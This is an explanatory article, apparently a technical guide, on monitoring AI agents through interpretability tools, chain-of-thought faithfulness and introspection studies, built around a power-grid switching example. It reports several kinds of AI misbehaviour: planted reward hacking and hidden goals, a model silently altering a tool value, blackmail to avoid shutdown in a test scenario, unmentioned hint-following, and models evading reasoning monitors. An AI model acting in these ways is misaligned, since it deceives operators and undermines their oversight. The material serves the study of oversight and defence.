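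A graph with a strong path from the 9:00 log entry to "line 12 out of service" and on to "open" would give the engineer a better answer than a probe could. But it would not explain why the agent used the log entry and ignored the 8:40 message, because the program held the attention fixed.

The path in a graph may also exist only in the replacement model and not in the agent. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided transcoders, the trained substitutes that such graphs often use, because transcoder features may not exactly match the model's own computation. Boppana and colleagues note that methods of this kind also scale poorly to very long texts, and an agent's context may include a week of logs. Each graph covers one output on one prompt, and a person must interpret it, so engineers can use graphs to investigate a few puzzling proposals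 but not to monitor all of them.

### Activations as a list of words

The next group of tools puts activations into words. The cheapest is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 ordinary prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J. The lens is then

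lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model wrote only 49. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reproduces a small example on an open model.

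For the breaker, the list might contain "line", "maintenance", "offline", "12" and "14". The engineer could conclude that the agent is processing an outage, but not whether it has assigned the outage to line 12 or line 14, because the list doesn't show which words belong together. The basic lens also can't list "out of service" as a phrase, because it gives only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this limit by deriving a direction for a whole phrase and scoring the activations against it in competition with other phrases. The engineer could then compare "out of service" with "in service".

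Some of the word lists make no sense to a human reader, and in roughly the first third of a model's layers most of them are noise. The words also cover only a small part of what the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can reconstruct. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. A sparse autoencoder that leaves 10 percent of the variation unexplained could therefore miss as much as the entire J-space accounts for.

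### Activations as sentences

An activation oracle is a copy of the agent's model that has been trained further to answer questions in ordinary language about the agent's activations. Researchers insert these activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on a somewhat newer processor, for one with 70 billion.

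The engineer can ask the oracle, "Does the model represent line 12 as in service or out of service?" But the answer may depend on the wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) handles this by asking a two-way question in both orders, using activations from three depths in the network, and comparing the oracle's scores for the two answers. If "out of service" leads by 1.2 when it comes last and by 0.2 when it comes first, its average lead is 0.7, and the order shifts that lead by 0.5 in either direction.

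Open questions work less well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's written confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Further training can create blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an oracle that answers most questions well may still fail on outages. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads activations from at most 2,048 tokens, about 2 percent of a 100,000-token log.

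*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that describes a language model's activations in text and needs no questions or labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation h, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction ĥ points in nearly the same direction as h, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

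A high cosine can look better than it is, because activations from the same layer tend to resemble one another. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore compares it with a floor, the average cosine between rebuilt activations and the wrong originals:

score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor).

With a cosine of 0.9 and a floor of 0.7, the score is only 0.67.

A description can be false even if its reconstruction score is perfect. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a timetable with a cancelled train" whenever the agent's activations represent a postponed outage. The reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activation exactly, but the phrase would mislead the engineer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information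 to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test by Slava Chalnev, who developed this type of autoencoder independently. His system's descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

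Researchers call an invented description a confabulation, and the frequency of confabulations is hard to measure. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that a description unrelated to the text is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was computing something unrelated to the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that the system models the whole range of activations that would fit a description. This slowed the growth of confabulation in three model families but did not eliminate it. The engineer should therefore treat a sentence such as "the model thinks line 12 is down for maintenance" as a lead to check with another method.

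### Testing whether the agent uses what a tool finds

A probe can correctly detect that the activations contain "line 12 is out of service" even if this has no effect on the proposal. The agent read those words in the log, so some trace of them is likely to remain in its activations whatever it goes on to do. To find out whether the proposal depends on that trace, the engineer has to change it and see what happens. One way of doing this is activation patching:

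1. Run the agent on the actual log and messages, and record its activations.
2. Run it on a copy that differs only in stating that line 12 is in service, and record them again.
3. Return to the actual log, but during the run replace the part of the activations that encodes the line's status with the value from the edited copy.
4. Repeat step 3 with a change of the same size in a random direction.

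If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the replacement in step 3 is

x′ = x + (s_edited − s_actual) u,

where s = u · x is the strength of the activation along that direction. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The agent picks its words partly at random, so suppose the engineer does 20 runs of each kind. The agent proposes opening the breaker in 18 of the unaltered runs, 4 of the patched runs and 17 of the runs with a random change. That would mean the proposal depends on the agent representing the line as out of service. If the patched runs had also produced 18 proposals, the agent might not use the line's status, or it might store the status in several places, of which the patch changed only one.

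In one such test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

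For 90 prompts, they then built a probe for the hidden concept without using the lens, and split the probe into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it as intended in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. Most of what the probe could read therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

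In another experiment, the model read eight short passages. The name of each passage's language appeared in the lens regardless of the model's task. When the researchers replaced Spanish with French in the model's internal state, the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A probe for the breaker's status could have the same problem. If the engineer trains it on the agent's answers to the question "Is line 12 in service?", it may pick up a representation that governs those answers but has no effect on the switching proposals.

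A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. The model broke lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens, and altering the count in the J-space did not move the line breaks. The count did appear when the researchers asked for it. An engineer who found no sign of an outage in the lens therefore could not rule out that the outage influenced the proposal.

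Patching can also locate the parts of a network that a behavior depends on. Zou and colleagues altered the activations at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token they had changed. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters gave the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell when the researchers restored the original output of one or two attention heads, which are small components of the network. Another group of 32 heads could suppress the answer even while other heads were still supplying the position. A probe could then find the position in the model's activations even though the model reports no change.

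### Looking for a flaw that someone planted

The tests above start with a known concept, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and check whether a tool reveals it. One such model learned to cater to imagined biases in the system that scored its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the model's top 25 lens words even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a normal model. An older lens, which omits the averaged table J, found neither word in the flawed model.

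They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were common at the start of its answers and almost absent in a model without that training. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the flaw and chose which words to count. An auditor who had never heard of the postponed outage would have to notice "maintenance" among many words that are normal for a grid agent.

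Searching for a flaw without knowing what it is comes closer to an auditor's job. According to the natural language autoencoder (NLA) team's summary on LessWrong, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model better with an NLA than without one, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered one, had an NLA describe the difference, and recovered the word for most of the models. This method needs a version of the model without the flaw for comparison. A grid company would have one if its agent started to misbehave after an update, but not if the agent had always misread postponed outages.

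Gurnee and colleagues also describe cases from their audits in which nobody had planted the flaw. In one, a tool returned a wrong value to Claude Opus 4.6, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The lens showed "secret" immediately after the wrong output. An operator would want to know if an agent had replaced a sensor reading, even with the correct value. But these are selected examples, and they don't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong.

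An AI agent's good record on a simulated grid may depend partly on its recognising the simulation. In one experiment, researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them its written reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from its activations, mentions of a test fell to 3 percent and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Engineers who have access to an agent's activations could repeat some of their tests with such directions removed before connecting it to the grid.

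### What can run on every step

The amount of computation each tool needs largely determines when it is useful. The figures below are rough calculations for an imaginary model with 70 billion weights, 8,000 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It performs about 70 billion multiplications to process one token. The figures for reading activations cover one layer.

| Tool | Extra multiplications per token | When to use it |
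|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,000 | Every step |
| One chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder | 8,000 | Every step |
| J-lens, one chosen word | 8,000 | Every step |
| J-lens, whole vocabulary | 0.9 billion | Every step, at a few layers |
| Sparse autoencoder with a million features | 8 billion | Steps that another monitor has flagged |
| Activation oracle or NLA | About 70 billion for each token it reads or writes | Flagged steps and investigations |
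| Activation patching | Several complete reruns of the agent | Investigations |
| Attribution graph | A separate analysis for each output | Investigations |

The table leaves out the compute and labor needed to prepare each method. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, even if the engineer then watches only one of its features. A probe takes little compute, but someone has to write and label the examples, and its error rate may change whenever the vendor updates the model. Oracles and NLAs appear to keep working better after small updates. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles, without retraining, to modified versions of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs also worked on modified models, with a noticeable loss of quality only in the largest model they tried.

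All of these measurements come from chat prompts, coding tasks, puzzles and similar text, and none involves an agent connected to a power grid or water system. A grid company would have to measure the error rates again on its own logs, including those from storms and equipment failures, when a probe is likely to be least accurate and the agent's mistakes matter most.

For the breaker, the most practical check is probably to compare a probe's output with the plant's measurements. SCADA already shows whether line 12 is carrying current. If the probe indicates that the agent represents the line as out of service while the meter reads 400 amps, software can hold the agent's switching proposal and alert the operator. With 200 proposals a day and a false alarm on 1 percent of them, the operator would have two extra checks a day. The engineer could then use patching to find out whether the agent's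 mistake about the line caused the held proposals.

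## What the system's own reports can be trusted for

A grid company that rents its agent from a vendor may have no access to the agent's activations, but it can still ask the agent why it wants to open the breaker on line 12. The reply might describe an action ("I read the current on line 12 at 10:14"), give a reason ("I propose opening the breaker because the line is out of service"), and make a claim about the agent's internal state ("I am operating normally"). All three statements sound equally confident. An engineer can check the action against records, but can check the reason only by experiment and can hardly check the claim about internal state without access to those activations.

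### What the agent says it did

An engineer can check what the agent says it did against the timestamped record of its queries and commands, without knowing how its neural network works. If the agent writes that line 12 carried no current at 10:14, the record shows whether it queried the line's current and what reading came back. If the reading was 400 amps, the agent's statement is false.

The engineer should also check the record for entries that the agent's account leaves out, because an account can omit a command even if every line in it is correct. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong value without telling the user, a program could have caught it by comparing the value in the answer with the value the tool returned. These comparisons work only if the agent cannot edit the record. Physical actions can also be checked against the plant itself, since the current through a line does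 not depend on what the agent or the software around it reports.

When the agent cites an outage on line 12 as its reason for proposing to open a breaker, it claims both that the line is out of service and that this is why it made the proposal. The engineer can check the first claim against SCADA data, but no record shows whether the second is true. To test the second, the engineer can delete the 9:00 outage entry from a copy of the log and see whether the agent proposes opening the breaker less often. This is similar to activation patching, but it changes the text instead of the activations, so it doesn't require access to them. The test only covers influences that somebody has thought to remove.

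### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C, or an answer key left in the file's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

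An engineer could try this on the agent with 60 past switching cases, adding a tag to each file that recommends a wrong action. Suppose the agent picks that action in 3 cases (5 percent) without the tag and in 27 (45 percent) with it, and in 18 of those 27 its reasoning never mentions the tag. The agent would then have taken the recommended action without mentioning the tag in 30 percent of all cases. Subtracting the 5 percent rate without the tag gives an unmentioned influence of 25 percentage points.

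The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues, who tested two models in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a thorough-looking explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one.

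Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Across all models, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The newer models do seem to disclose more, but a difference of a few points between two studies means little.

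Where the acknowledgement appears matters more for a control room. A simple keyword count found it in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so an operator who sees only the agent's conclusion would miss most of these acknowledgements. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If an agent behaves the same way, the influences it leaves out of its reasoning will often be shortcuts that usually work, such as copying yesterday's approved switching plan.

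Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including several recent commercial ones, on science questions that each model could normally answer. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The unmentioned influence, calculated as in the switching example, ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it left them unmentioned. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but omitted them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 omitted them most often but followed them at a moderate rate. A low rate of following bad hints is therefore no evidence that the agent will mention the ones it does follow.

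Training can make a model follow hints less often but also make it less open about following them. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple hints on four successive versions of an open model, OLMo-3. The version trained on example answers followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. It often derived the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would give the hinted answer anyway. The next stage trained the model to produce the preferred one of two answers. After that stage, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation that ended at the hinted answer. An operator would find this kind of error harder to catch, because the derivation looks like independent confirmation.

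### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

A system's explanation can also describe a computation it never performed. Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

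Other models also add by their own methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and proposed that they add by rotating along it, as on a clock. For example, on a circle with ten positions, six steps from 0 and then nine more lead to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59, without carrying. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model also uses to work out that six months after August is February.

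The model learned to explain addition from text in which people carry the 1, and it learned to add because right answers scored well in training. Nothing required its explanation to match its method, which makes the mismatch less strange. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that language models do not observe their internal states during training, so they can learn only indirect associations with those states.

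The answer of 95 is correct whichever method produced it, so the false description does no harm until somebody uses it to predict errors. An engineer who believed it would test for forgotten carries, but the actual method might instead fail when the rough estimate is off by ten, giving 85 or 105.

### Reasoning that the model has to write down

In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning can work even though the reasons it states are often incomplete. Some computations are too long for a model to finish in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results, and a monitor can read the steps that matter. If the model has already computed the answer internally, the text may only rationalise it.

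They tested this with hints that were harder to use. Each hint gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to find the hinted option, rather than the answer itself. Gemini models followed these hints little more often than chance and usually mentioned them when they did. Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their eleven models. The influence that GPT-5.5 did not mention fell from 38 points to 5. The largest remaining effect was 17 points, in Qwen3.5-122B, though that model received a different kind of hard hint.

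This supports the argument but doesn't settle it. A model may ignore a hard hint because it can't work it out, or because having to reason about it openly makes the model less likely to act on it. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Which hints are hard also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much writing out the reasoning improved each model's accuracy at decoding the hints. For multiplication of large numbers, the gain was 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could mostly do the multiplication silently. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they followed it without mentioning it in at most 30 percent of cases. Their openness in these cases is a habit learned in training, and further training could remove it.

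So in the breaker case, some parts of the agent's reasoning deserve more trust than others. Working out how the power on line 12 would spread over the neighbouring lines takes several steps, so the agent probably has to write them down, and a monitor can check them. Reading "out of service" in the log and treating the line as dead takes one step, so the agent could do it without writing it down or mentioning the 8:40 message.

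What a system's own reports can be trusted for may also change as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A system card passage in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that monitorability measures the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this with and without giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

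OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models like Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which the model was told to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Better behaviour can make up for worse monitoring, but only if the improvement is large enough. If an agent breaks a rule 10 times a year and the monitor misses a fifth of the cases, two violations go unnoticed. Two would also go unnoticed if its successor broke the rule 5 times a year and the monitor missed two-fifths of the cases.

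Astra uses looped transformers, which pass a token through some of the same layers several times. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. More computation per token would let a model do some reasoning silently that it now has to write down. A grid company that relies on monitoring the agent's reasoning should therefore repeat the hint tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

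### Asking about internal state

There is no text or plant record to check the agent's statements about its internal state against. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for when such a statement shows introspection. Suppose, for example, that the agent says, "I am treating line 12 as out of service."

- **Accuracy:** the statement is true. A probe might confirm it.
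- **Grounding:** the statement depends on the state it describes. If the engineer changed the agent's internal representation to "in service", the statement would change too.
- **Internality:** the influence runs inside the network. If the agent has already written "since line 12 is out", it could simply be reading its own text.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the agent registers something about its own state before or while reporting it. An agent that says "outage" only because something has pushed it towards that word does not qualify.

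To test whether a model can detect its own internal states, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, planted known ones. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it read a prompt that said researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the word correctly.

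Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the ordinary commercial models reported one, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Injecting the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

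The failures are more relevant to a control room. With "ocean" injected, one response falsely denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the concept was visibly affecting the text. Injections in random directions were also harder to notice. Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100, even at a higher strength. A corrupted file or a faulty update would probably disturb the network more like a random injection than like a clean concept. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly and describes the ability as highly unreliable.

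### Information that does not reach the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability to detect changes in their own computation in eight smaller open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations, for example by scaling them at one layer, and asked whether anything had changed. One measure was the probability that an altered run got a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, it was 0.5007, and guessing would give 0.5.

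Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on nearly every trial, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 95 percent of altered runs and 90 percent of unaltered ones. Yet linear probes could tell altered from unaltered activations with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75 percent in Mistral, and in later layers they made no errors on the test data. After Ferrara trained a copy of the Qwen model to report such changes, it answered all 200 test trials correctly. The activations already contained the information, but the original training had not taught the models to use it in their answers.

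Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in unaltered runs and 0.62 in altered ones, so it did carry a little information about the alteration. An operator who asked only for a yes or no would miss this difference. The result does not contradict Lindsey's, because his best models were much more capable and he injected recognisable concepts.

Ferrara also planned to compare questions asked immediately after a change with questions asked later, which matters because an operator usually questions an agent after it has acted. But the "delayed" version only removed the task and the model's answer from the context, with no time or further work between the change and the question. The models did no better than chance in either version, so it is still unclear whether a model's ability to report a change fades with time.

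Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what an operator might ask. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it, and in the next turn asked whether it had meant to. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it called the word intentional when he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word. The answer depended on a trace of the model's earlier state, so the model answered wrongly when that trace was false. If the operator asks the agent at 10:30 whether it meant to propose opening the breaker, a false trace could likewise lead it to answer yes.

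During training, a model's ability to report an internal state accurately can develop well after the state itself. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were correct 11.1 percent of the time, no better than chance. By the end of training, the model's accuracy had risen to 89.6 percent. It was only 37.7 percent when the researchers altered a different layer, so a single test is weak evidence of how well a model can report its internal states in general.

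Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to an agent's priorities. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each of whom gave hidden weights to five attributes, such as price and noise. They never trained the model to state those weights. At one point in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. Three times as far into training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A Gemma model of similar size gave accurate reports without this delay. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but never became good at describing their choices.

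An agent that a vendor has trained only on past switching decisions could pass its performance tests and still misdescribe its priorities. The engineer can check the stated priorities against the agent's choices, as Atkinson and colleagues did. If the agent reports giving overloaded lines three times as much weight as voltage, the engineer can present it with a few hundred pairs of options, estimate the weights from its choices, and compare them with the reported ones.

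The attention heads that Zou and colleagues identified suggest how the reporting process itself can introduce errors. Copying the output of one small group of heads from an altered run into an unaltered one made the models report changes that had not happened. Redirecting the attention of one or two heads in a later layer could make the models name the wrong place. Even without such interference, one of the three models reported a change in 37 percent of unaltered runs, averaged over six ways of labelling the answers.

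### Whether any of this is introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that these experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states and nobody could work it out from the input alone. The model must also perform second-order computation, meaning that it represents facts about its own representations instead of merely reacting to them.

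Some well-known tests fail the first condition. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model examples, and asked it to sort new ones. Success seemed to show that the model had access to those activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words' initial representations, before any of the model's layers had processed them, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better. When they changed the test so that the groups were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

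Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues question whether it meets the second. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were always true together, so a model that detected only that its state was unusual would have scored just as well. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues also note that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold, which might be reliable but would not be introspection.

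Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection if the report depends on the state, the influence is internal, and the report does not simply put the state into words. Their own task required naming the altered token, and a general sense that something is odd would not be enough for that. Rubin and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that a correct answer need not involve any broad ability to inspect the computation, though it doesn't rule one out, because a simple probe can find an altered sentence even in a network with random weights.

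Much of this disagreement is about what the word should mean, and an operator could use a reliable threshold alarm regardless of what philosophers call it. But the experiment with misleading prompts matters in practice, because an unusual log or message may cause an agent to report that something is wrong with its processing. The operator should check the inputs before concluding that the model has a fault.

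Geiping avoids the dispute by training models to report internal facts that have definite answers. Some networks divide certain layers into hundreds of parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Geiping asks which expert a given layer ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and the software can look up the correct answer. He finds that models can learn to answer these questions without losing other abilities. Engineers don't need the model's report when they can look up the answer, so the usefulness of this training depends on whether it also makes models more accurate about states that nobody can look up.

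### An agent that says it is operating normally

Suppose the operator asks the agent at 10:20 whether it is operating normally, and it says yes. The closest evidence comes from a variation in which Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without telling it about injections. The model reported something unusual in 20 percent of trials with no injection and 42 percent of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 responses under injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

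If something disturbs the agent's internal state on 10 of every 1,000 occasions, and its answers follow the same rates, it will give a reassuring answer on 5.8 of those 10 occasions and on 792 of the other 990. After a reassuring answer, the probability of a disturbance is

5.8 / (5.8 + 792) = 0.0073,

so the answer has lowered it from 1 percent to 0.73 percent. An answer that something is unusual would raise it to 2.1 percent, but an operator who asked every hour would get about five false alarms a day. A model like Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer whatever Ferrara did to it, would leave the probability at 1 percent.

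The missed postponement is an even harder case because nothing has disturbed the agent. It read an outdated entry and processed it in the usual way, so its reply of "operating normally" might be true even though line 12 was still live. Like the regular signal from a pump controller, the reply shows that the model is running and the connection works, but it is no reason to dismiss an alarm from a probe, a meter or a colleague.

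The operator would learn more by asking the agent for statements that software can check, such as its last few commands, the time of its newest SCADA reading and the status of each line. An agent that had missed the postponement would probably list line 12 as out of service. Software could compare that with the meter reading, as it would a probe's output, without access to the activations.

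## When the written reasoning trails the decision

Comparing the agent's list of line statuses with the meters can expose its mistake about line 12 once it has proposed opening the breaker. The grid company might prefer to catch the mistake sooner by having a monitor read the agent's reasoning before the command goes out. But even if everything in that reasoning is true, the agent may have decided to open the breaker many sentences before it says so.

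### How a text can be late

Suppose the agent reads the log and the messages, writes 400 tokens of reasoning, and names the breaker in its last sentence. Its network has processed the whole log before it writes the first token. By then its activations may favour "open" so strongly that nothing it writes will change the outcome. Yet the agent still writes about the load on the neighbouring lines and compares two switching orders, so a person reading along would think it was undecided. Answer commitment is the point at which a model's internal state settles its final answer. The text's delay is the number of tokens or sentences from that point to the point where a reader could tell what the answer will be.

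Training does little to keep that delay short. Boppana and colleagues point out that it usually rewards reasoning models for the final answer. Their text therefore tends to stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehoods, but it can run long and omit that the model is already confident. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, it may not have settled on an answer early. Evaluators therefore need to measure whether the text trails the decision for each kind of task.

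### Three ways to look for the answer early

Boppana and colleagues gave two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science problems that take several steps to solve. At successive points in each model's reasoning, the team used three methods to predict which option the model would choose.

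The first method is an attention probe, which reads the activations of every token so far and learns which tokens deserve the most weight. If xₜ is the activation at token t and q is a list of learned numbers, the weight of that token is

aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ),

and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations. In the 1,000-token outage log described earlier, ten tokens scored 8, the rest scored −1, and the plain average of −0.91 hid the outage. If q · x is 4 higher for those ten tokens than for the others, each counts about 55 times as much, and the weighted average becomes 2.2. On MMLU, the best attention probe named R1's eventual answer 88 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. The same kind of probe trained on random labels managed 28 percent, which suggests that the real one was reading out the model's answer and not solving the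 questions itself.

The second method, forced answering, cuts off the reasoning at some point and makes the model answer immediately. The researchers inserted a marker that ends the reasoning, then the start of an answer, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the four answer letters.

The third method uses only the text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far, then either named the option the first model was heading for or replied that it couldn't tell. It was instructed not to solve the question itself.

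On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 percent over the whole reasoning and the monitor's from 35 to 95, the average slopes are 0.1 and 0.6, and the gap is 0.5. They treat this gap as the difference in information gained per step:

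| Model and questions | Probe and text monitor | Forced answer and text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the gap almost vanishes on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, about half of it remains.

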